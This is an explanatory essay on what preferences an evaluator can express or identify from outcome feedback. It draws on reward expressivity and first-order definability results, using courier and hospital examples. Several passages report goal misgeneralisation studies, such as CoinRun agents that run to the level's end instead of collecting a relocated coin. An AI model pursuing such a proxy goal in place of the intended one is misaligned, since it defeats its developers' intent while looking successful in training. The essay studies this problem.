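# Which preferences an evaluator can express from outcome feedback alone

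## The evaluator, the outcomes and the question

Outcome feedback is a way of directing an AI system by judging the results of its behaviour, without prescribing the behaviour. An evaluator looks at a result and approves it, scores it, or picks the better of two results. The evaluator could be a person choosing between two chatbot answers, a test suite that passes or fails a program, or a language model that grades another model's essays. Developers then use these judgments to train the system or to choose among its outputs.

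Real evaluators get tired, disagree and run out of time. We set those limits aside here and consider an evaluator that never makes mistakes and gives feedback on outcomes forever. Whether it can convey a given preference depends on what it sees, what form its verdicts take and what the preference is about.

### Terms

Suppose a courier leaves a parcel on a customer's porch and sends the customer a photograph of it. The photograph is the *outcome*, meaning whatever the evaluator sees of a run, either its end state or a record of it. The vase in the parcel may have cracked, but the customer can't see that in a photograph of the box. *Outcome feedback* is a verdict, comparison or score that depends only on the outcomes shown, so a customer who gets the same photograph twice has to give it the same verdict twice, whether or not the vase cracked.

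A *history* is the sequence of states or observations in one run, along with the actions if they are recorded. For example, a courier collected a parcel at nine, took the bridge, rang the bell and left the parcel. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in each situation, and it can include random choices. The courier's policy might be to take the bridge unless the radio reports a jam, and in that case to toss a coin between the tunnel and the ring road. Because traffic varies, one policy can lead to many histories.

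A *reward* is a number received at one step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the run. For a delivery driver, the tip at each door is a reward and the day's total is the return. Researchers often discount later rewards by multiplying each by a factor γ (gamma) for every step of delay. Tips of 2, 0 and 4 give a return of 6 without discounting, and with γ = ½ they give 2 + 0 + ¼ × 4 = 3. A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current step. For example, a tip is Markov if the customer bases it only on this delivery and not on last week's.

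A *preference* is a relation that settles which things are at least as good as which others. For example, a customer may hold that a parcel in the hall is at least as good as one on the porch. If she also holds that the porch is at least as good as the hall, she is indifferent between them. A *weak ordering* ranks all the items, so it allows ties but not incomparable items. She might rank the hall first, the porch and a neighbour's flat equal second, and the rubbish bin last. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) contrast someone whom an apple and a banana would satisfy equally with someone who has no preference at all. They also point to the philosophical argument that virtues such as justice and mercy cannot be compared.

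Preferences also differ in what they rank. The customer can rank photographs (outcomes), days (histories), delivery rules (policies) or the actual condition of the vase (world states). Agreement on one of these rankings does not guarantee agreement on another, and much confusion about feedback comes from switching between them.

### Expressible, identifiable, adopted

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes the evaluator's position with two characters, Alice and Bob. Alice has a task in mind and has to write a reward function that will get Bob, a learning agent who maximises reward, to pursue it. The task is separate from any signal that could convey it to Bob, and Alice may know far more about the world than Bob can represent.

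A preference is *expressible* when some feedback rule of the given kind represents it exactly. For Abel and colleagues, a reward function realises a task in a given environment when the values or returns it produces from the starting state satisfy the task's constraints. This definition does not involve learning, which they leave for later work. A preference is *identifiable* when unlimited feedback of the given kind rules out every rival preference. A trained system has *adopted* a preference when it pursues that preference, including in situations outside its training.

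An evaluator can express a preference through rewards even when the training outcomes don't distinguish it from another preference. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any reward, so the reward function expressed a preference for runs that reach the coin. But in every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. Rewarding the agent for reaching the right-hand end would have produced the same rewards, and no number of such levels could have distinguished the two preferences. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

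The same thing can happen with a more practical task. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent that learns to predict whether code is correct from labels that are always right. Predicting whether the code is correct and predicting what the human engineer would answer are both optimal on the training data, but they lead to different answers on adversarial code.

Neither case involves a badly chosen reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes "goal misspecification", in which the goal is an imperfect proxy for the intended one, from "goal misgeneralisation", in which a system draws the wrong lessons from its training data, and it uses the coin as its example of the latter. An evaluator can misspecify a preference even when it could have expressed that preference correctly.

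Agents can keep using a proxy after the feedback has ruled it out, and they can learn the intended goal before the feedback has ruled out its rivals. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, placing the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner. Once that region covered more than a single spot, heading for the corner no longer always earned the reward, yet the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the CoinRun result, found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. The agent learned this intended goal even though its training feedback had not strictly excluded a rival such as "take the coin if it is near the end, and otherwise run to the end".

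Where the feedback doesn't determine an agent's preferences, the learner and its past do. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one target and then on another, and tested which of two objects each agent would go for. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did. After the second stage, agents still favoured features they had come to value in the first, even when the second target lacked them. When the two targets shared a feature, swapping the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably. The agents were small networks in toy mazes, so these particular effects may not carry over to language models. But one such case is enough to show that two agents can receive identical feedback in their last stage of training and end up with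 different goals.

Adoption is therefore largely an empirical question about training. This reference covers expressibility and identifiability, which are questions about the feedback itself that one can settle by proof.

### What counts as a rival

Feedback need not identify a reward function exactly, because some differences between reward functions are harmless. Doubling every tip, for example, doesn't change the courier's reasons for preferring one route to another. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise. It treats a source of feedback as a function *f* that takes a reward function *R* to all the data that unlimited feedback would yield. If *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂), the data cannot distinguish *R*₁ from *R*₂. Let *g*(*R*) be whatever one wants the reward function for, such as the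 best policy. The feedback is good enough for that purpose if *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂) always implies *g*(*R*₁) = *g*(*R*₂). *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) sets a similar standard, requiring an infinite, exhaustive set of preferences to contain enough information to infer a reward function that is equivalent in behaviour, even if its numbers differ.

Even by this forgiving standard, some natural kinds of feedback fall short. Take two customers with these values for a delivery:

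| Outcome | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel in the hall | 10 | 10 |
| Parcel on the porch | 9 | 1 |
| Parcel lost | 0 | 0 |

Customers A and B both rank the hall above the porch and the porch above a lost parcel. If each compares pairs of outcomes without error, their answers will always match. But suppose the courier can either leave the parcel on the porch or hand it to a stranger on the stairs, who will carry it into the hall half the time and vanish with it the other half. A values the porch at 9 and the stranger at 5, so A prefers the porch. B values them at 1 and 5, so B prefers the stranger. Scores express each customer's preference between the two policies exactly, but error-free comparisons of single outcomes cannot identify either preference. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that noiseless comparisons carry only ordinal information, which is insufficient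 when the environment involves chance.

An evaluator who sometimes makes mistakes can convey more about their preferences than one who never does. In a common model of human error, the evaluator chooses an outcome worth *x* over one worth *y* with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*x*−*y*)), so mistakes are frequent when the values are close and rare when they are far apart. Customer A would then choose the hall over the porch about 73% of the time and customer B about 99.99% of the time, and after enough repetitions these frequencies show how far apart the values are. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on unlimited data and on errors of precisely this form, which it would be unwise to expect from human raters.

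### The reward hypothesis, and goals as a language

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* (2004) is a strong claim about what feedback can express. It comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from reward, and holds that every goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* disputes this for Markov rewards, and Bowling and colleagues work out the conditions under which it holds.

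Testing the hypothesis requires a definition of a goal that doesn't depend on reward functions. If a goal is just a reward function, the hypothesis is trivially true. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, propose borrowing a distinction from linguistics and logic. The syntax of a language is the form of its expressions and the rules for combining them, and its semantics is what the expressions mean. Abel and Ho suggest treating rewards as syntax. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, just as a price means nothing without a currency. Adding rewards over time, usually with a discount, and averaging over chance outcomes gives a value. That value refers to something outside the numbers, a preference over policies.

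Someone must also choose explicitly how value relates to preference. If Alice divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, she might count a reward function as expressing that division when every acceptable policy has a higher value at the start than every unacceptable one. Once she has fixed such a rule, she can ask whether any reward function expresses a given preference, much as one can ask whether a language has a sentence with a given meaning. Abel and colleagues proved that some preferences over policies have no Markov reward function that expresses them.

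The analogy also covers synonyms. Two reward functions can differ in every number and still mean the same thing, just as an active sentence and its passive counterpart describe the same event. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours. To stay motivated, she also rewards herself whenever she improves on the previous day's time. With that bonus alone, her best plan is to slow down and speed up again indefinitely. The remedy, from Ng and colleagues in 1999, is to penalize her for getting slower as well. The general method is to pick a function Φ on states and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward. If Φ is zero where the run ends, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(starting state). Every policy from that start gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

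Abel and Ho then compare about a dozen goal languages, and expressive power is only one consideration. Markov reward permits dynamic programming, an efficient method of computing values step by step. Lexicographic goals, which use a second concern only to break ties on the first, can express more, but Abel and Ho list them as not permitting dynamic programming.

People can reasonably disagree about whether to define a goal by preferences over histories or over policies. Bowling and colleagues start with preferences over histories and derive preferences over policies from them. They worry that if a goal is an ordering of behaviours, it already specifies the behaviour, leaving an intelligent agent little to compute beyond carrying it out. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) adds that preferences are only one way to express goals, and that others will probably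 be developed.

An evaluator who judges only outcomes cannot express a preference between policies that always produce the same outcome. Suppose one courier rings the bell and another never does, but both produce the same delivery photograph every time. A customer can reasonably prefer the policy of ringing, but cannot express that preference by judging the photographs. Some evaluators can express even less. If a customer can tell only whether two photographs are the same, the language available for their feedback contains a single relation, sameness.

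## What can be said when outcomes can only be told apart

Suppose the customer never sees the courier's photographs. A clerk holds them and will tell her only whether two photographs show the same outcome. She can ask as many questions as she likes, but she has to build her rule for judging deliveries from the answers alone. A short proof using only ordinary logic shows that such a rule cannot favor any outcome over another.

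### Formulas and rearrangements

A *formula* is a statement with blanks. "x is the same as y" has two blanks, x and y, and is true of some pairs of outcomes and false of others. In first-order logic, the simplest formulas state that two things are equal or that a named relation holds between them (ten Cate and Comer, *Interpolation in First-Order Logic*, 2025). Longer formulas combine these with "and", "not" and "there is". Since the customer has no relation except sameness, she can only write formulas like "x differs from y, and there is a third outcome that differs from both".

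In *Definable preferences* (1998), the economist Ariel Rubinstein calls a preference *definable* in a language if some formula of that language is true of exactly the pairs for which the preference holds. Rearrangements make it possible to show that a preference is not definable without checking infinitely many formulas.

A rearrangement, or permutation, replaces each outcome with an outcome, using every outcome exactly once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Constants* gives an example with five letters, in which A goes to C, C to E, E to D and D to A, while B stays the same. This leaves the set of all five letters unchanged but turns the set of vowels, A and E, into the set of C and D. *A Combinatorial Version of the Svenonius Theorem on Definability* (2013) says that a rearrangement preserves a relation if the relation holds between things exactly when it holds between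 their replacements. An *automorphism* is a rearrangement that preserves everything in the vocabulary.

### Only four relations

The proof has four steps.

1. *Every rearrangement is an automorphism.* A rearrangement never sends two different outcomes to the same place, so two outcomes are the same exactly when their replacements are the same. Sameness is all that the vocabulary contains.
2. *Every formula keeps its truth value when replacements take the place of the originals.* Step 1 shows this for "x is the same as y". If two formulas keep their truth values, so do their negations and the formula that joins them with "and". If some outcome z makes "there is a z such that…" true of x and y, then the replacement for z makes it true of the replacements for x and y, and reversing the rearrangement gives the converse. There is no other way to build a formula.
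3. *A definable relation treats all pairs of different outcomes alike.* Some rearrangement sends the hall to the bin and the porch to the depot. By step 2, a definable relation that holds between the hall and the porch also holds between the bin and the depot. In the same way, a definable relation that holds between one outcome and itself holds between every outcome and itself.
4. *Two yes-or-no questions therefore settle the whole relation.* Does it hold between an outcome and itself, and does it hold between different outcomes? There are four possible pairs of answers, and a formula exists for each.

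| Holds between an outcome and itself | Holds between different outcomes | Relation | Meaning if read as "at least as good as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Empty | None, because every outcome is at least as good as itself |
| Yes | No | Identity | All outcomes are incomparable |
| No | Yes | Difference | None, for the same reason as the empty relation |
| Yes | Yes | Everything | All outcomes tie |

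If the customer's rule put the hall strictly above the porch, swapping the two would show that it also put the porch strictly above the hall, which is a contradiction. So she must be indifferent between all outcomes or, if incomplete preferences are allowed, find all of them incomparable.

Tarski (1986) arrives at the same four relations in *What are Logical Notions?*, a 1966 lecture published after his death. He proposes to call a notion "logical" if no rearrangement of the universe changes it, and finds that only two classes of individuals meet this condition, the class of everything and the empty class. So if the customer approves or rejects photographs one at a time, her rule has to approve all of them or none. She can't express a preference through scores either. The relation "x scores at least as high as y" ranks all the outcomes, so it has to be the relation in the last row of the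 table, and every outcome gets the same score.

A more powerful logic doesn't add any relations either. Lindenbaum and Tarski proved in the 1930s that every relation definable in *Principia Mathematica*, whose language can also talk about classes of things and classes of classes, is unchanged by all rearrangements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McGee extended this in 1996 to a language with infinitely long formulas. But a weaker language, first-order logic without the equality sign, cannot express two of the four relations, as *The Mystery of the Fifth Logical Notion* points out, so an evaluator that couldn't tell outcomes apart at all would be left with "always" and "never".

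### Adding names

The customer can do much more if the clerk also tells her whether a photograph is a particular one, say the one of the hall. Her vocabulary then contains a name, and she can write "x is the hall and y is not", which puts the hall above everything else. A name is equivalent to a feature that only one thing has. *On Kinds of Indiscernibility in Logic and Metaphysics* (2011) shows how to define either from the other, given equality.

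Names help because they reduce the number of automorphisms. A rearrangement now preserves the vocabulary only if it leaves the hall where it is. Tarski describes the same effect in geometry, following the mathematician Felix Klein. If a geometer allows fewer transformations of space, more notions stay unchanged under them, so the geometer can draw more distinctions. In the extreme case, the geometer names four points and allows only transformations that leave them in place. The only such transformation moves nothing, and the four names amount to a coordinate system. Four names are enough in geometry because every other point has its own set of distances from them. Sameness establishes much less about the other outcomes, only that they differ from the named ones.

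For this reason, outcomes without a name still have to tie. Suppose the customer has names for the hall and the bin only, and her rule puts the neighbour's flat above the porch. Swap the flat and the porch and leave everything else in place. Nothing with a name has moved, so this is an automorphism, and the rule must also put the porch above the flat. No ranking can do both. The same argument works for any two outcomes without names. (If incomplete preferences are allowed, the unnamed outcomes can all be incomparable with each other instead.)

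The customer can express any ranking that places all the unnamed outcomes level with each other. She lists the hall and the bin by name and describes every other outcome as "neither the hall nor the bin".

This lets us count what names add. Suppose there are five outcomes: the hall, the porch, the neighbour's flat, the depot and the bin. They have 541 weak orderings, of which 120 have no ties, 240 have four levels, 150 have three, 30 have two and one ties all five. If only the hall and the bin have names, the customer can rank just three items: the hall, the bin and the other outcomes as a group. Three items have 13 weak orderings, of which six have no ties, six have two levels and one ties all three. These include "the hall is best, the bin is worst and the rest are in between", but none of them ranks the flat above the porch.

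| Outcomes named, out of five | Rankings the customer can express, out of 541 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 13 |
| 3 | 75 |
| 4 | 541 |
| 5 | 541 |

As long as the list of outcomes is complete, the fifth name adds nothing, because the customer can already pick out the last outcome as "none of the other four". If the courier leaves the parcel in a hedge, which isn't on the list, that description covers both the hedge and the fifth outcome, and the customer has to rank the two equally.

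The number of rankings the customer can express depends only on the number of names, as long as at least one outcome has no name. With two names, the customer can express 13 rankings whether there are five outcomes or ten, although ten outcomes have 102,247,563 weak orderings. When the possible outcomes are practically unlimited, as with a chatbot's answers, almost all of them are tied under any list of names a person could write.

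### Patterns in histories

Sameness is more useful when the evaluator judges histories. Suppose the customer ranks three-day records of deliveries, and the clerk will compare any entry in any record with any other. She still can't describe a single delivery, but she can distinguish five patterns:

- *aaa*: the same outcome every day
- *aab*: the same outcome twice, then a different one
- *aba*: a change, then a return to the first outcome
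- *abb*: a change that lasts
- *abc*: three different outcomes

The formula for *aba*, for example, is "the first entry is the same as the third and differs from the second". The five patterns again have 541 weak orderings, and this time she can express them all without any names. Ranking *abc* first, *aaa* last and the other three tied in between rewards novelty, and the reverse order rewards repetition. The number of patterns grows with the length of the record, from 5 for three days to 115,975 for ten.

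All this depends on the clerk being able to compare entries within records. If the clerk can compare only whole records, each record is just another outcome, and the customer is again limited to the four relations.

Two records with the same pattern must tie. This takes a little more proof than the case of single outcomes, because a formula can compare an entry in one record with an entry in the other. Suppose the rule prefers hall–porch–bin to porch–bin–hall. Replacing hall with porch, porch with bin and bin with hall turns the first record into the second and the second into bin–hall–porch, so the rule also prefers porch–bin–hall to bin–hall–porch. Making the same replacements again shows that it prefers bin–hall–porch to hall–porch–bin. These preferences form a cycle, which no ranking allows. The argument works for any two records with the same pattern, because repeating a rearrangement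 of finitely many outcomes eventually returns every outcome to its starting place.

Rubinstein's *Defineable Preferences* (1999), the sequel to his 1998 paper, describes a woman who arrives in a foreign town and compares possible boyfriends by the lists of girls they have dated. She knows none of the girls and can tell only whether two entries are the same. In another version, an entrepreneur compares job candidates by lists of past employers he knows nothing about. Rubinstein shows that in both cases a ranking can depend only on the pattern of repetition in each list and on how many girls or employers there are altogether.

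The total number of possible outcomes matters because a formula can refer to "every" outcome. Suppose the customer prefers records that include every possible outcome. With three possible outcomes, this rule ranks *abc* above all other patterns. With two, it ranks *aab*, *aba* and *abb* above *aaa*. With four or more, no three-day record can include them all, so all patterns tie. Rubinstein shows that for any such formula the ranking eventually stops changing as the number of outcomes grows.

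An evaluator that sees several outcomes at once, in no particular order, can count the distinct ones. *Abstraction Principles and the Classification of Second-Order Equivalence Relations* (2018) notes that purely logical vocabulary cannot distinguish individual objects but can distinguish some sets of them. According to Tarski, the logical properties of a set are essentially those concerning its number of members. So an evaluator that knows nothing about poems could still prefer a batch of ten different poems to a batch of ten copies of one.

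These rules can be useful, but they don't take quality into account. Under the novelty rule, a courier who leaves the parcel in the hall, then on the porch, then with a neighbour scores the same as one who leaves it in the bin, then in a hedge, then in the river.

### Judging outcomes one at a time

Tarski asked what counts as logic, and Rubinstein asked which preferences an economic agent can describe. Applying their results to AI feedback requires the further assumption that the evaluator follows a rule it can state in its vocabulary. Rubinstein defends a similar assumption about people in *Decision making and language*, a chapter of his book *Economics and Language* (2000). He argues that people often deliberate in words, so their language restricts the preferences they can hold. He thinks the case is stronger for families and organisations, whose members have to put a decision rule into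 words to share it. A company that writes guidelines for its raters is in much the same position.

But evaluators don't have to follow a rule. The customer could score each of the five photographs individually and express any of the 541 rankings, however poor her vocabulary. The same is true for any finite set of outcomes if she has time to judge them all.

I think this objection is correct, but names are still needed. To use the scores later, someone has to check whether a new photograph is the one that scored 10, the one that scored 9, and so on. Each check is about a particular outcome, so a table of verdicts works as a list of names. A formula for the table has one clause for each entry.

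A general rule such as "indoors is better than outdoors" also applies to photographs that nobody has taken yet, which the table doesn't list. A learner that has only the table, and can tell only whether two outcomes are the same, has no basis for ranking one unlisted outcome above another, because swapping the two leaves the table unchanged. If a trained system does rank one above the other, the ranking must come from something else in the learner, such as its architecture, its earlier training or the features it uses to represent outcomes.

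More feedback leaves fewer outcomes unjudged, but if the possible outcomes are unlimited, the evaluator will only ever have judged finitely many. Language models are close to this situation. Developers often train a reward model on people's rankings of sample answers, then use it to score any answer. Its score for a new answer depends on which old answers it treats as similar, so two reward models can fit the same rankings perfectly and still score the next answer differently. Similarly, the CoinRun rewards did not determine what the agents should do once the coin had moved.

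A human evaluator would probably judge a new photograph sensibly, but she would do it by noticing a feature of the photograph, such as that the parcel is indoors. Expressing that feature requires a vocabulary that can say more than whether two outcomes are the same. Logicians have general theorems, such as Beth's, that bear on which preferences a vocabulary with features can define. *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (van Benthem, 2025) restates Beth's theorem in terms of structure-preserving maps like the rearrangements above.

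## What named features and relations add

An evaluator that can name a feature can judge outcomes that nobody has seen yet. Suppose a doctor evaluates a system that plans treatments, and each outcome is one patient's record at discharge. She can name two yes-or-no features, "the patient recovered" and "the patient is in pain".

### Kinds of outcome

Two features sort the records into four kinds: recovered without pain, recovered with pain, not recovered without pain, and not recovered with pain. Records of the same kind must tie, for the same reason that unnamed outcomes had to. If Ana and Ben both recovered without pain, the doctor can't rank either record above the other.

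The doctor can rank the four kinds in any order, with or without ties, because each has a formula, such as "x recovered and x is not in pain". There are 75 such rankings, called weak orderings: 24 have no ties, 36 have three levels, 14 have two levels, and one ties all four kinds. One ordering ranks by recovery first and uses pain only to break ties. Another ranks painless recovery highest and treats the other three kinds as equally bad.

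With *k* yes-or-no features there are at most 2ᵏ kinds of patient, and fewer if some combinations never occur. If the features are "recovered" and "died", no patient has both, which leaves three kinds and 13 rankings. Going from two independent features to three raises the number of kinds from four to eight and the number of rankings from 75 to 545,835. Yes-or-no features can also encode numerical scales, and four are enough for a pain score from 0 to 10. But two patients who differ only in something that no feature covers will tie, however many features the doctor has.

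Kinds also determine whether any rule fits the verdicts an evaluator has already given. In a survey of logic in knowledge representation, Jung and Knorr (2025) describe the problem of finding a formula that, given some background knowledge, is true of every positive example and false of every negative one. If the vocabulary consists only of features, such a formula exists exactly when no kind contains both an approved and a rejected record. If the doctor approves Ana's record and rejects Ben's, she must be responding to something her two features leave out.

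### Relations between outcomes

A relation can separate outcomes that share every feature. Suppose a courier can leave a parcel in any of five rooms in a row, and the customer's vocabulary contains only "next door to". She can describe the end rooms as those with a single neighbour, then the rooms next door to them, and then the middle room as the one left over. She can't distinguish the left end from the right, because flipping the row preserves "next door to". She can therefore express 13 rankings of the three kinds of room, counting ties.

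If the five rooms form a circle, each has two neighbours, and rotating the circle can move any room to any other room's position. All five must therefore tie, so knowing which rooms are neighbours doesn't help her on its own. Naming one room, such as the entrance, would let her distinguish it from its two neighbours and from the two rooms further away.

| Five rooms and the customer's vocabulary | Kinds of room | Rankings |
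|---|---|---|
| Circle, "next door to" | 1 | 1 |
| Circle, "next door to" and a name for the entrance | 3 | 13 |
| Row, "next door to" | 3 | 13 |
| Row, "a one-way door leads from x to y" | 5 | 541 |

In the last case, the doors all lead the same way along the row, so the only automorphism leaves every room in place. The customer can describe each room without naming it, starting with "the room that no door leads into". Jung and Knorr call such descriptions referring expressions, and give "the capital of France" as an example.

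### The automorphism criterion

Every automorphism preserves every first-order definable relation, by the same proof as for sameness. *Definable coordinate geometries over fields, part 1* (2025) points out that if the set of outcomes is finite, every relation that all automorphisms preserve is also first-order definable.

The row of five rooms with ordinary doors illustrates why. A complete description of it is "There are exactly five rooms, *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *e*. *a* is next door to *b*, *b* to *c*, *c* to *d* and *d* to *e*, and no other rooms are next door to each other." Adding "x is *a* and y is *c*" gives a formula that is true of exactly the pairs that some automorphism maps the first and third rooms to. This group has two pairs, the first room with the third and the fifth room with the third. Any relation that every automorphism preserves is made up of whole groups like this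 one. There are only finitely many groups, so joining their formulas with "or" defines the relation.

This fails for infinite sets. Suppose the outcomes are possible days of recovery, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and the vocabulary contains only "earlier than". Day 1 is the earliest, so an automorphism must leave it in place, and likewise day 2 and every later day. The only automorphism therefore moves nothing and preserves every set of days. But one can number all the formulas, and Cantor proved that no numbered list contains every set of whole numbers. Some sets of days therefore have no formula, including the set of even-numbered days.

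*A Combinatorial Version of the Svenonius Theorem on Definability* discusses the remedy, which dates from 1959. If a relation is not definable, some rearrangement preserves the named features and relations but changes that relation, though the rearrangement may exist only in a different set that makes the same first-order sentences true. For the days, one such set has the ordinary days followed by an extra stretch of days with no beginning or end, in which even and odd days alternate. Moving every extra day forward by one preserves "earlier than" but turns even days into odd ones. *Definable coordinate geometries over fields, part 1* shows that it is enough to search a family of enlarged sets called ultrapowers. Every ultrapower of a finite set is a copy of it, so the simple criterion works for finite sets.

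Some infinite sets need no such remedy. *Decidability of definability* (2010) gives the simple criterion for any structure whose first-order description has only one countable model, up to relabelling its elements. An infinite set of patients sorted by a few yes-or-no features meets this condition, so what holds for kinds of outcome also holds for infinitely many outcomes.

The criterion also fails for a single rule that has to work in every situation, even if each situation is finite. Suppose the doctor now judges whole wards. An outcome is a ward's record of whether each patient recovered, and she wants to approve the wards where most patients did. For a ward of seven, she can use the sentence "at least four different patients recovered", but in a ward of nine, four recoveries are too few. Each ward has a sentence that gives the right verdict for it, and rearranging the patients within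 a ward doesn't change how many recovered. However, the criterion doesn't determine whether one sentence is right for all wards.

### Padoa's method and the meaning of "harmed"

*Padoa's method*, named after the mathematician Alessandro Padoa, is a simple way to prove that a vocabulary cannot define a term across situations. To use it, one finds two situations that contain the same things and agree on the whole vocabulary but differ on the term. Any formula in that vocabulary has the same truth value in both situations, so it can't define a term that applies differently in each.

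ten Cate and Comer illustrate it with height. "Tallest" is definable from "taller than", because the tallest person is the one whom nobody is taller than. But "taller than" isn't definable from "tallest". If Ana is the tallest of three people, Ben may be taller than Cal or Cal taller than Ben. The two situations agree on who is tallest and differ on who is taller than whom.

Now suppose the doctor wants the system to avoid harming patients. By "harmed" she means that treatment left a patient worse off than she would have been without it. Her vocabulary covers only a patient's condition at discharge, such as whether she is alive, in pain or able to walk unaided. Consider two situations:

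- Dora has a knee operation and afterwards walks with a stick. Without the operation, the knee would have healed completely.
- Dora has the same operation and afterwards walks with the same stick. Without the operation, she would have lost the use of her leg.

Her condition at discharge is the same in both cases, but the operation harmed her only in the first, so no formula that refers only to conditions at discharge can define "harmed".

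Adding her condition at admission may not help, since she could have arrived with the same limp and the same pain both times. What would help is the feature "worse off than she would have been without treatment", but then the doctor has simply added the idea she was trying to define. (Whether she could find out what would have happened is a separate question, about facts the evaluator cannot observe.)

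A detailed enough description of the knee at admission may well determine how it would have healed, in which case the two situations can't both be possible. Padoa's method is always relative to a background theory, a set of sentences that must be true in both situations. If medicine supplied laws of healing and the vocabulary included the state of the cartilage, this pair of situations might no longer qualify, and the doctor would have to look for another.

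van Benthem compares this with what philosophers call *supervenience*. Harm supervenes on the physical facts if any two situations with the same physical facts also agree on who was harmed. He remarks that the idea is attractive partly because it connects two realms without necessarily reducing one to the other by a definition.

### Beth's theorem

The Dutch logician Evert Beth proved that in first-order logic, if there is no suitable pair of situations for the doctor to find, a definition must exist.

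A theory *implicitly defines* a term if any two situations that satisfy the theory, contain the same things and agree on the rest of the vocabulary also agree on the term. It *explicitly defines* the term if it proves the term equivalent to a formula in the rest of the vocabulary. By Beth's theorem, a first-order theory implicitly defines a term if and only if it explicitly defines it. So if the theory doesn't explicitly define a term, Padoa's method can always establish this, because two situations exist that satisfy the theory and differ only on that term, provided that infinite situations are allowed.

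The proof that ten Cate and Comer give relies on Craig's interpolation theorem. Whenever one first-order formula implies another, there is a formula between them that uses only the vocabulary they share. For example, "there are cats, and all cats are big and green" implies "some cat or dog is big". Between them is "some cat is big", which mentions neither green nor dogs. For "harmed", the proof goes as follows:

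1. Write out the theory twice, replacing "harmed" with a new word, "harmed\*", in the second copy.
2. If the theory implicitly defines "harmed", the two copies together imply that everyone who is harmed is harmed\*. Since proofs are finite, a finite part of each copy is enough.
3. Rearrange this as an implication from "the original copy is true and x is harmed" to "if the starred copy is true, x is harmed\*".
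4. The two sides share everything except "harmed" and "harmed\*". By Craig's theorem, there is a formula D between them that uses only the shared vocabulary.
5. Given the theory, being harmed implies D, and D implies being harmed\*. The star only marks a change of name, so D also implies being harmed. D is the definition.

If a first-order theory implies that the physical facts settle who was harmed, then harm can be defined in physical terms, although the definition may be long and explain little. Supervenience without definability is possible only if the theory is not first-order or one of the theorem's other conditions fails.

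Definitions can be hard to find. Ten Cate and Comer consider paths in a network of one-way connections. "Reachable in exactly four steps" is easy to define from "reachable in exactly two steps", by taking two steps twice. Padoa's method shows that it can't be defined from "exactly three steps". But "exactly five steps" can be defined from "three" and "four" together, which they leave as an exercise. One answer is that y is five steps from x when there is a place z such that z is four steps from x, and y is four steps from every place that z is three steps from. If there is a five-step path from x to y, the stop just before y can serve as z. Conversely, z is three steps from the first stop after x on a four-step path from x to z, so y must be four steps from that stop and therefore five steps from x.

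Beth's theorem fails if only finite situations count, as *Logic for Unambiguous Context-Free Languages* (2016) notes. Suppose a nurse marks the first bed in a row and every second bed after it. In a finite row, the order of the beds determines which ones have marks, so Padoa's method finds no two situations with the same order but different marks. Yet no first-order formula about the order of the beds defines "marked" in every finite row. If one did, the doctor could use it to write "the last bed has no mark", which is true exactly when the number of beds is even. No first-order sentence about order can express that.

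If infinite rows count, there is a suitable pair. We can build it by extending an endless row with an extra stretch of beds that has no beginning, like the extra days described earlier. Nothing connects the marks in that stretch to the first bed, so the marks can fall on either half of the stretch's beds.

The failure for finite situations led the computer scientist Phokion Kolaitis to define a logic that allows implicit definitions themselves. Similar failures occur when the language is restricted. *Finite-variable logics do not have weak Beth definability property* (Andréka and Németi, 2014) proves that, whenever formulas are limited to a fixed number of variables, three or more, some term has exactly one possible meaning in every model of a theory but no explicit definition within that limit. *Preservation and definability for the fluted fragment* (2026) proves a similar failure for another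 restricted form of first-order logic, including when all situations are finite. An evaluator whose guidelines have to stay simple may therefore be able to fix a term's meaning completely and still be unable to define it explicitly.

### A game with two wards

Real wards are finite, so the doctor needs another way to find out whether "most patients recovered" has a first-order definition. The doctor can use Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé games, which work for both finite and infinite situations.

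The game has two players, Spoiler and Duplicator, and two wards. In the north ward, four patients recovered and three did not. In the south ward, three recovered and four did not. In each round, Spoiler picks a patient from either ward and Duplicator answers with a patient from the other. Duplicator wins if, after the last round, each recovered patient picked is paired with a recovered patient, and two picks in one ward are the same person exactly when their partners in the other ward are.

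Suppose they play three rounds. Spoiler picks a recovered patient in the north ward, and Duplicator picks a recovered patient in the south ward. Spoiler then picks a second and a third recovered patient in the north, and Duplicator wins by answering each time with another recovered patient in the south.

Duplicator would have won whatever Spoiler picked. Whenever Spoiler returns to an earlier patient, Duplicator returns to that patient's partner. Whenever Spoiler picks someone new, Duplicator picks someone new with the same result. Each ward has at least three patients who recovered and three who did not, so Duplicator can't run out of matching patients in three rounds.

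In a fourth round, Spoiler would win by picking the last recovered patient in the north. All three recovered patients in the south already have partners, so Duplicator has no matching patient left to pick.

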